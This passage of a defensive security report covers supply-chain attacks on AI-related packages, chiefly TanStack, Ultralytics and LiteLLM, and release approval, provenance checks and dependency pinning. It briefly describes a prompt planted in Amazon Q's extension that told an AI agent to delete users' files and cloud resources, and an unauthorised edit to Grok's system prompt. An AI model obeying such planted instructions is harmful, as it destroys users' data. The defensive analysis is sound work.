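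The packages included Mistral AI's client libraries for JavaScript and Python, and guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks the inputs and outputs of language models. The security firm Wiz documented the Python versions as mistralai 2.4.6 and guardrails-ai 0.10.1, according to AppSec Santa (2026). The worm could reach these libraries through any machine that had an infected package and held credentials to publish another one. The libraries didn't need to depend on TanStack's code, so a list of their dependencies wouldn't show the connection.

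Grafana Labs was another victim. The company says in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion stayed within its GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

The May worm, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, came from an existing family. The security company Snyk counts more than 500 packages in the first Shai-Hulud wave in September 2025 and 492 in the second that November. StepSecurity attributes the TanStack attack to TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy compromise that reached LiteLLM, but researchers had not attributed the 2025 waves to that group.

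The worm kept spreading with valid provenance. On June 1 it reached at least 32 Red Hat packages, which together had about 80,000 weekly downloads, according to Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42. On August 4 someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and released malicious code from its main branch. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* says this wave hit more than 1,280 packages. Endor Labs counted far fewer, so the larger figure may refer to package versions.

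### Whether the provenance was level 3

Several reports on TanStack said the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations". SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2.

The reports correctly said that the malicious packages would pass a signature check, which was the most urgent thing for users to know, but they got the level wrong. Level 3 requires that one build cannot put false entries in a cache that another build uses, and that build steps cannot reach the platform's signing secrets. The TanStack attacker put false entries in such a cache and then used the signing identity from inside the build.

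Users can't tell a release's SLSA level from a valid signature alone. Under SLSA's model, someone assesses a build platform and then trusts its signing key up to a certain level. The mark that npm shows beside a package with provenance gives no information about this assessment. A company that requires level 3 from its suppliers should therefore ask which builder produced each release and who assessed that builder.

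SLSA also says that a level 3 platform would have prevented this attack, which is true for the route through the cache. If the hostile code had instead arrived in a compromised dependency that the release job downloaded afresh, level 3 would have kept the code from accessing the signing secrets, but the code could still have altered the package before the platform signed the package's attestation. SLSA largely acknowledges this, saying that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the resulting attestation can recover from it.

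Its description of the attestations as accurate is too generous. The attestations listed the correct builder, repository and workflow, but the workflow's publishing step had been skipped and other code had sent the files to npm. Anyone who reads that `release.yml` produced a package will assume that the steps in that file produced it. Level 2 provenance can't support that assumption when hostile code is running in the same job.

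### A TanStack release under a verification policy

Suppose the example company's editor extension uses TanStack Router, and the company checks each new version against a written policy before accepting it. This is how the policy would treat one of the malicious versions published at 19:20:

| Field | Expected value | Malicious release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and signature | Hash matches, certificate and log entry are valid | Hash matches, certificate and log entry are valid | Pass |
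| Builder | GitHub-hosted runner | GitHub-hosted runner | Pass |
| Repository | TanStack/router | TanStack/router | Pass |
| Workflow | `release.yml` | `release.yml` | Pass |
| Branch | main | main | Pass |
| Run status | Success | Failure | **Fail** |

A policy that checked nothing beyond the branch would have let the worm in. A signature check doesn't show the status of the workflow run, so the company has to look up the run on GitHub. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't do this.

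The policy should also hold every new version until its run has ended, because workflows publish before they finish. npm received the first batch at 19:20:39, and GitHub marked the run as failed at 19:20:47. A lookup in those eight seconds would have found the run still in progress, as would a lookup just after a genuine release.

TanStack could have used the same signal itself. According to SLSA, an alert on packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. Such an alert will sometimes be false, because a genuine workflow can publish correctly and then fail at a later step, such as posting the release notes. A failed run is a good reason to hold the version and ask the maintainers about it.

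The check would have caught the malicious version only because the attacker broke the tests. If the tests had still worked, the run would probably have succeeded and the malicious version would have passed every row.

The repository row also needs to specify the permanent owner and repository numbers. A release made through the npm naming flaw that Bloom Security found would carry a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, at an address the real maintainer had given up. A policy that compares only names would accept the release, but comparing the numbers would expose the substitution.

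### Ultralytics and other releases under the same policy

Patch Day Alert repeats a claim by the firm Enclave.ai that TanStack was the first documented case on npm of a project signing malware this way. An earlier case occurred on PyPI in December 2024, when Ultralytics, which develops widely used computer-vision models, published four malicious versions of its Python package in two rounds.

Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the malicious Ultralytics versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 to December 4 and 5. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), these came through the project's real GitHub workflow and had attestations. Investigators could tell from the attestations that the malicious code was either in the repository or had been added during the build, so they didn't have to start by looking for a stolen PyPI token. They later found that the attacker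 had inserted the code through the build cache.

The attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 on December 7, this time using an old PyPI token that was still available to the workflow, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. An installer that required provenance would have blocked them, but not the earlier pair.

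PyPI's advice after the attack was to avoid both `pull_request_target` and shared caches when building releases. TanStack was using both seventeen months later.

The policy gives mixed results on the two Ultralytics rounds and on other attacks from 2026:

| Release | How the attacker published | What the build provenance would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first round | Through the real workflow, by way of its cache | Probably nothing |
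| Ultralytics, second round | With a leftover token | It is missing |
| Red Hat, June 2026 | From short-lived side branches | The wrong branch |
| AsyncAPI, July 2026 | Through the real workflow, from unauthorised commits | Probably nothing |
| keyv, August 2026 | From the main branch, through a stolen account | Probably nothing |
| dforge-mcp, September 2026 | From the main branch, through a stolen account | A commit that the attacker made |

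The Red Hat row shows why it helps to check the branch as well as the repository. Those packages had genuine signatures and came from Red Hat's own repositories, but a policy that allowed only the main branch would have blocked them.

The attestation for dforge-mcp is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit. Anyone who followed it to that commit would have seen the altered workflow. To catch the change, an automated policy would have needed source attestations or a rule that holds any release whose workflow file has just changed.

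On November 9, 2026, attackers released malicious versions of two tools from Ethersphere, which develops software for the Swarm decentralised storage network. The malicious bee-js library was the latest version on npm for about 75 minutes, and the malicious Swarm Desktop stayed on GitHub for about eight and a half hours. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the attackers used the project's own release automation. A maintainer blamed stolen pipeline credentials, while Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) describes the maintainers' accounts as compromised. Replacing the pipeline credentials won't help if an attacker can still log in as a maintainer.

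Few people seem to have installed either version. Socket estimated about ten downloads of bee-js, and the desktop app's counter had reached 65. Both counts include researchers. But Swarm Desktop's built-in updater could offer the malicious version to many Windows and Mac users within ten minutes of its release. Those users never choose a version themselves, so a check has to happen inside the updater. Ethersphere's replacement contains the same code as the last good version and is signed with a newly issued Apple certificate.

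### Whether provenance gives false confidence

Some maintainers now think provenance can do harm. In the Axios attack, someone tricked a maintainer into installing malware and took over his logged-in browser sessions. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), by a Node.js maintainer whom the attackers also approached, argues that provenance would have correctly identified him as the publisher while an attacker controlled his machine. The essay calls provenance "worse than useless" in that situation because it makes a malicious package look credible.

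The argument about what a signature can't show is correct, but its Axios example is partly hypothetical and conflates the publisher's identity with the build's provenance. Someone who publishes directly from a stolen session produces no attestation from the project's build workflow, so a user who requires one will reject the release. To get past that check, the attacker has to push a commit and run the real workflow. The attackers behind keyv and dforge-mcp did this without much trouble, but they left public commits, and a second reviewer could have stopped them.

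How much provenance protects people also depends on whether their tools check it. In its Ultralytics analysis, PyPI wrote that missing provenance would become apparent at install time "once tools begin" to record what provenance to expect, so Python users could not count on that protection in December 2024. The essay describes a separate audit command on npm that checks the records. According to CloudSEK, the malicious dforge-mcp release would have passed that command, because the command verifies signatures but cannot determine what the maintainers intended.

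For the example company, a workable policy for incoming packages has these rules:

- Record the expected builder, repository number, workflow and branch for each important dependency, and have a person approve any change to them.
- Reject a version without provenance if earlier versions of the same package had it.
- Hold a version until its workflow run has finished, and send failed runs to a person.
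- Require source attestations from projects that produce them.

Applying these rules to thousands of transitive packages would take more work than most companies can manage. SLSA addresses this with a verification summary attestation, for which a trusted verifier examines all the evidence about an artifact and signs a single verdict. Other users can check that verdict instead of repeating the examination. The example company could issue one of these attestations for each gateway release. Its customers would then have to trust the company's checking, so they should ask what the verdict covers.

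### Rebuilding the package independently

A rebuilder builds the published source again on separate infrastructure and distributes the result from its own repository. It doesn't share the original pipeline's cache or credentials, so a poisoned cache there can't affect the rebuild. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same inputs always produce identical files, anyone can compare the two results to see whether something entered the original during the build.

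Rebuilding the packages from source and comparing the results would have worked well against the TanStack attack. The malicious packages contained a file of about 2.3 megabytes that was not in the project's official source. A rebuild from the same commit with an empty cache would have produced packages without it. The same method should have exposed the first round of the Ultralytics attack, where the malicious code also entered during the build.

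Rebuilding a package to check it offers no protection when the attacker has changed the source. A rebuilder of keyv or AsyncAPI would have reproduced the malicious package exactly, and the matching hashes would have been falsely reassuring. Rebuilding also fails to expose a malicious build dependency if both builds download it. A rebuilder needs the project's lock file, and somebody still has to examine the dependencies it lists.

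Another limit of rebuilding is delay. A rebuilder can start only once the source is public, but the TanStack worm began stealing credentials as soon as people installed the packages. Rebuilding protects users only if they wait for the rebuilt version or the comparison before installing. They also take on a new supplier, which could be compromised or slow to deliver an urgent security fix.

The example company could avoid much of the delay by rebuilding its own gateway before publication. A second build service, with no access to the first one's cache or secrets, would build the approved commit, and the publishing job would run only if the hashes matched. The company would first have to remove harmless differences such as timestamps and file order, which should be manageable for a package written mostly in Python. The container would take more work because its system libraries change between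 builds unless the company pins every one. This method doesn't work for model weights, which need different checks.

For a small team whose build is already close to reproducible, I would add this second build before moving to level 3, but for a team whose builds never match, I would move to level 3 first.

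## Requiring approval before a release is published

A second build that matches the first shows that the example company's gateway came from the commit it names, but not that anyone agreed to release it. On October 21, 2026, an attacker who controlled two LiteLLM engineers' accounts used one to start a release and the other to approve it, and LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published a malicious version.

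### Approving the source, the build and the publication

A reviewer who approves a source change agrees that specific lines may be merged into a branch. Approving a build means agreeing that a specific workflow may turn a specific commit into files, and approving publication means agreeing that those exact files may be released under the project's name.

Many teams review source changes and automate everything after that, so a merge leads straight to a public release. This is safe only if nothing except the merged code can affect the release.

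| Approval | How a release can skip it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Source change | Someone commits with a token that doesn't have to wait for review | Amazon Q Developer, July 2025 |
| Build | A merge starts the release workflow, and nobody checks what else enters the build | TanStack, May 2026 |
| Publication | Someone uploads files to the registry with a stolen token | LiteLLM, March 2026 |

Each approval should apply only to the exact content that was reviewed, because otherwise an attacker can wait for the approval and then change what is released. A source approval should lapse when the author pushes another commit, a build approval should cover the workflow file as well as the commit, and a publication approval should list the hashes of the files.

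### Mechanisms for approval

A protected branch accepts changes only under conditions that the project sets. On GitHub, a project can require approving reviews, cancel them when new commits arrive, and require approval of the final version from someone other than the last person to push. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the project removes that exception, and can also edit them. The rules cover only the branches they name, so they don't stop a release from another branch. SLSA's Source Track adds a signed record that the rules were active.

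When a publishing job declares a GitHub environment with required reviewers, GitHub pauses the job until one of them approves. An environment can list up to six people or teams as reviewers. Two other settings need attention, one that stops people from approving runs they started themselves and one that stops administrators from skipping the wait. On private repositories, GitHub has reserved required reviewers for its Enterprise plan.

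An approval on GitHub doesn't prove that a person looked at the release. A program with a reviewer's token can approve a release through GitHub's API without the reviewer's password or second login factor.

A registry can also hold a release back. In the staged publishing design GitHub announced for npm in December 2025, an uploaded version stays unpublished until a package owner approves it with two-factor authentication. PEP 694, a specification for uploading to Python registries, describes a staging area where a project can test its files before publishing them together, but it doesn't require a second person to approve the release. Approval at the registry has an advantage over approval on GitHub, because someone who has taken over the GitHub organisation would still need an owner's registry login.

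Some projects publish under an npm tag other than `latest`, or as a pre-release on PyPI, and promote the version later. Most installers skip such a version by default, but it is already public and anyone can install it by number. GitHub's draft releases stay hidden, which suits desktop apps that people download from GitHub. However, anyone with write access can publish a draft, and drafts have no effect on a package registry.

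The strictest arrangement requires a physical object for approval, such as a laptop that holds the only login for the approving account, or a security key that someone has to touch for each release. An attacker who steals tokens from a server doesn't get the laptop or the key. LiteLLM used such a device until the week of the October attack.

### The key that LiteLLM never revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists a private release repository, trusted publishing, signed container images, unchangeable container tags, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. An engineer would start a release, and that account would approve it.

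The October attack began outside this process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a key committed to a public repository in May. This was the master key to a running copy of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, which the company uses to run coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but did not revoke the master key.

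Overwriting a commit doesn't make a leaked key secret again, because others may have copied the key and GitHub often keeps the old commit available to anyone who knows its hash. LiteLLM's key still worked on October 10, more than four months after the leak.

xAI made a similar mistake in 2025. The security firm GitGuardian warned an employee on March 2 about a key on GitHub that gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. The key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). In both companies, somebody knew about the exposure and the key stayed valid. A revocation task should remain open until someone has tried the old key and seen the service refuse it.

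The agent platform held a GitHub token so that its agents could open pull requests, which were a substantial part of LiteLLM's work. *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, reports 43 open and 160 closed pull requests in the main repository after three weeks. The token belonged to an owner of the GitHub organisation, and LiteLLM had not limited its permissions, so anyone who got into the platform could control every repository.

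Opening a pull request requires much less access than that. A bot account that could push branches to selected repositories but not edit workflows or settings would have limited the attacker mostly to proposing code.

### How the attacker published version 1.107.0

The Hacker News gives LiteLLM's timeline. All times are UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | Someone at LiteLLM commits the master key to a public repository |
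| October 10 | The attacker uses the key and takes the owner's GitHub token from the agent platform |
| October 10, 22:11 | The attacker runs workflows on throwaway branches to steal two engineers' tokens, then deletes the runs |
| Week of October 19 | LiteLLM lets any two engineers start and approve a release |
| October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and changes the release pipeline |
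| October 21, 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI |
| October 21, 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| October 21, 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| October 21, 12:06 | A researcher at the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
| October 21, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| October 21, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker Hub tags |

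According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker worked from three accounts, altering the pipeline and starting the release from one, giving the approval from another, and erasing the run history from the last.

The changed pipeline fetched its source from the repository Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The official source tag for 1.107.0 was clean, so someone reading the official code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. But the build records for the container image listed the lookalike repository. A customer who compared that name with the expected one would have rejected the image, even though its signature was genuine.

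Later findings showed that the controls the attacker defeated were not independent, although LiteLLM had initially described them as "multiple independent security controls". The leaked key gave access to the owner's token, which gave access to the other two. Together, these credentials were enough to change the pipeline, start the release, approve it and delete the records.

Early reports also gave a different source for the tokens. LiteLLM first thought the attacker had found them in the logs of an exposed internal gateway, where they could have appeared in Claude Code's responses. It has since replaced this account with the one about the master key.

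According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the security firm Wiz estimated that the malicious package was downloaded about 49,000 times. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected. Unchangeable container tags kept older versions from being replaced, but they didn't protect users of moving tags such as `latest`, which pointed to the malicious image for more than two and a half hours.

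The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that, on the day of the attack, LiteLLM revoked the stolen tokens, deleted the registries' trusted links to its GitHub organisation, and removed every user from that organisation except one who was unaffected. In November it replaced its stored image-signing key with short-lived signing certificates. Attackers can no longer steal that key, but the change would not have stopped 1.107.0, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed that version.

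### Why LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule

LiteLLM said it had temporarily relaxed the rule so that it could release more often and backport bug fixes to older versions that customers still run. Its release engineers were already overloaded. On October 6, LiteLLM had finished a fix for a critical vulnerability in enterprise deployments and begun giving it to those customers privately, before telling the public. LiteLLM (2026) says that for the next three weeks it had to build, test and publish every release and backport twice, once for the public and once for the private registry. Distributing the security fix therefore probably added to the pressure to relax the rule.

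The attacker already had all three tokens when LiteLLM changed the rule, but waited until that week to publish. The timing may be a coincidence, although an owner-level token would have let the attacker watch for such a change.

It is less certain that the old rule would have stopped the attack. The two engineers' tokens could not have supplied the approval, because the approving account was tied to the laptop. But an owner of a GitHub organisation can normally edit an environment's list of reviewers, and the attacker had already overridden branch protection. If LiteLLM's approval depended on a setting that the owner's token could change, the laptop would have added only one more step to the attack. The list of reviewers therefore needs to be protected as well as the approver's login is.

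The attacker first overrode branch protection more than 90 minutes before publication, which also left a chance to stop the release. It was about three in the morning in California, so an email alert might have gone unread. An automatic hold would have worked better. The example company could block publication for a day after anyone changes branch protection, the release workflow or the list of approvers, unless a second person confirms the change from a separate device. The hold has to run outside the GitHub organisation, or someone with an owner's token could remove it.

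### How much a second approval adds

Suppose ten engineers can start releases, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their GitHub account each year. The figures are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

| Approval rule | What the attacker needs | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any one of the ten accounts | 18.3% |
| Any second engineer, with independent thefts | Any two of the ten accounts | 1.6% |
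| Any second engineer, where one stolen account gives access to another | Any one of the ten accounts | 18.3% |
| A device-locked account, also with a 2% chance of theft | Any one of the ten accounts, and the device-locked account | 0.4% |

The first row is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, the chance that at least one engineer's account is stolen. Requiring a second approval cuts this by a factor of about eleven if the thefts are independent, but adds no protection if one stolen account can supply both approvals. LiteLLM's situation in October was close to the third row because the attacker used the first GitHub token to get the other two.

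The risk also depends on how many people are eligible. If a release requires two named accounts, with no substitutes, the probability that both are compromised in a year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If any two of ten engineers can publish a release together, the attacker has 45 possible pairs to target and the probability rises to 1.6%.

The 0.4% in the last row applies only if nobody can replace the device-locked approver. If one of the ten engineers is an owner who can edit the list of approvers, the figure rises to 2.3%, and most of that comes from the owner's account alone.

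Thefts of engineers' credentials are rarely independent, because engineers install the same tools, receive the same phishing messages and store tokens in the same places. To find out how far two approvals overlap, a company can list everything one engineer's account can reach, including workflow secrets, logs, agent platforms and approval settings. If the list includes a way to approve as somebody else, anyone who steals that account can give both approvals, even if the company's policy requires two people.

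### Inspecting the finished files

Claude Code 2.1.88 exposed its internal source in March 2026 through a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code to the original source and can include that source in full. A source review would probably have missed this, because build tools routinely create source maps and the mistake was including one in the package. The reviewer has to check the package that users will receive. For the example company's editor extension, that means comparing the new package's file list and sizes with those of the last release, and stopping the release if any file isn't on an approved list.

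Besides packaging mistakes, this simple comparison would have flagged the large unexplained file in each of TanStack's malicious packages. LiteLLM 1.107.0 contained new files that Python runs automatically at startup, even in programs that never load LiteLLM. However, the comparison has to cover every file that users can install. The Hacker News lists seven prebuilt packages of 1.107.0 for different systems, and a source archive that contained none of the malicious files, only an altered build configuration. Someone who inspected only the source archive might have approved the release.

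The Amazon Q attack would have been harder to spot from a list of files. The attacker had inserted a prompt into the extension, telling an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. To find it, the approver would have needed to compare the contents of the old and new extensions, or at least the parts that run commands or instruct a model.

A test that ran the new code might also have caught it, since the syntax error that protected users stopped the code from working. AWS could have required both checks without slowing ordinary development, because neither is needed until the extension is ready to publish.

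Approval can also catch ordinary mistakes. On September 3, 2026, LiteLLM's developers merged a fix for a fault that made the gateway use more and more memory. Two days later, they marked version 1.100.0 as stable, but it did not include the fix. LiteLLM reports that one customer then had two waves of crashes, with a single process reaching 61 gigabytes of memory. An approver could have asked which recent fixes were missing from the release.

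The inspection should run where people who can edit the release workflow can't change it. LiteLLM's attacker rewrote the pipeline and could have deleted any check inside it. The approver should then approve the hashes of the inspected files, and the publishing job should reject files with any other hash.

### Treating prompts as releases

In May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which did not involve a package. xAI said that the edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Because people can circumvent a review process that is only a convention, as someone did at xAI, the system that serves the prompt has to enforce the process.

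xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. The checks address the fault directly. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders follow changes, but it doesn't prove that the bot is running the published text. For that, the serving system would have to load only approved versions and record the hash of the version it used for each answer.

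The example company should do the same with its agent's prompt. Each change would need a version number, a comparison with the old text, a set of tests and a second person's approval. The production system would accept only approved prompts, and the people who write prompts could not edit the live one directly. Anthropic's tests on every system prompt change, introduced after the quality problems in Claude Code, cover part of this process. They can detect a drop in performance, but they may miss a malicious edit that targets a subject they don't cover.

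Operators sometimes have to change a prompt within minutes because a model is giving harmful answers. An operator can let one person on duty restore any earlier approved version but still require a second person to approve new wording. An attacker who stole the on-duty person's login could cause a nuisance by restoring an old prompt, but could not publish a new one.

Other files can change a product in the same way. In January 2026 someone at LiteLLM merged a badly formatted entry into its file of model prices. Nobody had released a new version, but according to LiteLLM's report, users on older versions lost cost tracking for newer models until developers reversed the change about 20 minutes later. Any file that installed software fetches and acts on while running needs approval before it goes live, which may happen as soon as it is merged.

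### The cost for projects that release every day

Approval takes time, and LiteLLM's experience shows that people remove controls that slow their work. On October 27, LiteLLM published its critical fix in four release lines, from 1.103 to 1.106. During the private period, a fix for four lines required eight releases, because LiteLLM published each release twice. If an approver needs 15 minutes per release, approving such a fix takes two hours.

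The approver can avoid most of those two hours by reviewing the change once, since it is the same in all eight releases, and then checking that each package differs from its predecessor only by that change. A program can prepare the comparisons. A team with daily releases can also approve them in a single session at a fixed time, and a second locked device at another site would allow approvals on days when nobody is in the office.

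A daily release may not need human approval if few people depend on it. The example company could publish development builds automatically and require approval for stable versions. The development builds would need a separate package name, because PyPI grants upload permission for a whole project. A pipeline that can publish a development build under the gateway's name can also publish a stable version.

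An approval usually takes minutes, so requiring one usually adds little delay to a release. Delay can be dangerous when the release fixes a vulnerability. LiteLLM now assumes that attackers use AI models to examine each public release for signs of what it fixed, so users need the update quickly. LiteLLM deliberately withheld its October fix from the public for three weeks. The slowest part was making sure customers knew about the fix and had installed it, which made the private period a week longer than planned. Removing the device-locked approval would have saved very little of that time.

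If a team has to relax its rule, the exception should have an end date and keep the two approvals independent. Someone should also check for unresolved credential leaks first. In LiteLLM's case, that check might have found the master key that still had to be revoked.

### Projects with one maintainer

A project with one maintainer has nobody to give a second approval. The maintainer can ask someone from a related project to approve releases, but that person may be away when an urgent fix is ready, and their account becomes another target for attackers. For a small library with a few releases a year, this may still be worth arranging.

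A maintainer with no second approver can use a separate device to approve releases. The pipeline prepares the release, and the maintainer approves it with a security key that isn't used for everyday work and has to be touched each time. Because the same person makes both decisions, this isn't full release approval and won't catch that person's own mistakes, but it does stop an attacker who has stolen only a token. Publishing by hand with strong two-factor login gives similar protection.

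A waiting period is easier to set up. GitHub lets a project delay a job for a fixed time before it can use an environment. If the maintainer gets a message when the wait begins, a delay of a few hours gives them a chance to cancel a release they didn't start. The message should go somewhere an attacker with a stolen GitHub account can't delete it. This depends on the maintainer reading the message, and outside researchers can't help during the wait because the package isn't public yet. With LiteLLM 1.107.0, an outsider reported the attack 27 minutes after publication, before PyPI or LiteLLM had removed anything.

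## Choosing, pinning and delaying dependencies

PyPI served LiteLLM's malicious October release for 1 hour 44 minutes. Anyone whose tools stayed on an older version during that time did not get it from PyPI, even though LiteLLM's own approval had failed. People who install software can't repair a publisher's release process, but they can decide which outside code to accept and how soon. The example company is in this position with every package in its gateway and editor extension.

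An installer's procedure has six steps:

1. List all components, including transitive dependencies, build tools, models and the MCP servers that agents use.
2. Remove the components that the product doesn't need.
3. Lock the rest to exact versions and hashes, and install only from the lock file.
4. Set a cooldown on every machine that can pick new versions.
5. Stop packages from running code during installation, and look for files that run code whenever the language starts.
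6. Fetch packages through an internal mirror for the builds that would do the most damage if an attacker got into them.

A lock file protects a build until somebody updates it. The cooldown protects the update, so a company needs both.

### Listing and removing components

A list of a product's dependencies has to include indirect ones, not just those its developers declare. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, so a company can be running it without having chosen it. After the March attack, a security team needed to know within minutes whether LiteLLM version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 was installed anywhere. A bill of materials for each release provides that information for shipped products. It doesn't cover test jobs and developers' laptops, where the bad versions were also installed, so those need a separate inventory.

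Two common formats for software bills of materials can describe models as well as code. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP maintains, has covered models since version 1.5 in 2023. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added an AI profile with version 3.0 in 2024.

| | CycloneDX | SPDX AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| How a model appears | A component with an optional model card | A package with extra fields for AI |
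| Training data | Datasets in the model card or as separate components | A companion dataset profile, with "trained on" and "tested on" links |
| Performance and limits | Metrics, intended uses, technical limitations, fairness assessments | Metrics, limitations, hyperparameters, a safety risk rating |
| Models it derives from | A pedigree section for ancestors and variants | Ancestor and descendant links |
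| Hash of the weights | Optional | Optional |

The example company can use whichever format its customers' tools read. Filling in the optional hash matters more, because without it a customer can't check whether the model on disk is the one listed.

Both formats work best for components that can be listed before the product runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that bills of materials are structurally incomplete for agents, because components loaded at run time also determine what an agent does. An MCP server supplies the agent with tool names, natural-language descriptions and parameters, all of which affect its decisions. An ordinary entry with the server's name and version omits these details, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes an extended bill of materials that records them. The operator of a remote server can also rewrite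 a description without publishing a package. The company can cover part of this gap by saving each tool description with its hash and holding any changed description for review.

Once the list exists, the easiest protection is to remove unneeded components. Test tools don't belong in the production container, and a program that calls only one model provider may not need a gateway library. Reviewers should also check how a proposed change alters the lock file, since one new declared dependency can add dozens of transitive packages.

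### How well AI projects pin their dependencies

Of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, 2,054 (88%) would have accepted the malicious March versions. FutureSearch found that 283 of these stated no version and 1,388 stated only a minimum. Another 383 set a maximum too high to exclude the malicious versions.

This is partly deliberate. If two libraries in the same program require different exact versions of LiteLLM, nobody can install them together, so libraries usually state a range and leave the locking to the application. A library's own lock file doesn't help its users, because a fresh installation chooses versions again. When the example company publishes its gateway on PyPI, it should therefore also publish a lock file for customers to install from.

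Agent configurations have a similar weakness, with less justification. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories with coding-agent setups, of which 1,063 configured MCP servers. In 24.5% of those 1,063, at least one server declaration named a package without a version. Such a declaration can bring in different code on another machine or another day, although a cached copy may delay the change. The study measured declarations, not what agents ran, and its sample favours repositories that advertise agent tooling.

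Coding agents do somewhat better when they edit a project's declared dependencies. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that agents added new dependencies in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests and stated a version for 75% of the packages they added. The 75% includes open ranges such as "1.0 or later", the kind that left most of LiteLLM's dependents exposed.

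An exact version can also have known vulnerabilities. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) tested ten language models and found that they specified at least one vulnerable version in 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model. Most of the vulnerable versions had a critical or high severity rating. All ten models chose the same small set of vulnerable versions, which the paper attributes to a bias in their training data. A second model would therefore be a poor check on the first, and the company should look up the versions in a vulnerability database instead.

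*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the repositories of 52 open-source language models. Only 58% had a file declaring their dependencies, and about three-quarters of those repositories included a package version with a known vulnerability. Many of the 52 are research repositories from around 2021, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. But anyone who copies a model's published setup also inherits any vulnerable dependencies in it.

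*On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that Java projects in the Maven ecosystem very commonly pinned popular libraries to outdated versions, even where a compatible upgrade existed. A team that pins its dependencies to avoid undiscovered malware in new releases also needs to schedule regular updates, or it will accumulate known vulnerabilities.

### Why a list of versions is not a lock file

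Many Python developers treat the output of `pip freeze`, which lists the installed packages and their versions, as a lock file. According to PyPI, this output isn't a lock file, because a lock file must also contain hashes of the package files.

The same version number can refer to different files. A mirror or a second package index may serve another file under the same name and number. Even on one registry, a version can include several files for different operating systems, and the maintainer doesn't have to upload them all at once. Someone with a stolen publishing token might therefore add a file to a recent version that users already trust. Checking the version number wouldn't stop an installer from accepting that file, but comparing hashes would.

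Hashes help only if the installer enforces them. pip has a setting that makes installation fail if any package, including a transitive dependency, has a missing or incorrect hash. Other tools have a mode that stops if the lock file and the declared dependencies don't match. Build jobs should use that mode, because otherwise they may update the lock file without warning and fetch something new.

A matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is safe. If a developer had regenerated a lock file while the malicious LiteLLM versions were available, the lock file would have recorded their hashes, and the hash check would have passed on every later build until the registry or mirror stopped serving those versions. Teams should therefore review lock file changes as they review code.

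### What the LiteLLM downloads show

PyPI's figures from March 2026 allow an estimate of how many LiteLLM users had no working lock. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which is roughly 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. PyPI used about 1,700. Over the 2 hours 32 minutes (152 minutes) of exposure, the 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions come to this share of the usual rate:

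119,000 ÷ (1,700 × 152) = 119,000 ÷ 258,400 ≈ 46%

The share is 39% or 53%, depending on which end of the weekly range is used. PyPI puts it at 40 to 50% and concludes that these installations were unpinned and took the newest version each time.

The estimate is rough. The attack began on a Tuesday morning in Europe, when traffic was probably above the weekly average, which would make the true share lower. Downloads also include those by mirrors and security scanners, so they don't equal infected machines. Still, even if the share were a third, a very large number of systems would have run the latest upload, whether it came from LiteLLM's publisher or from someone with the publisher's stolen token.

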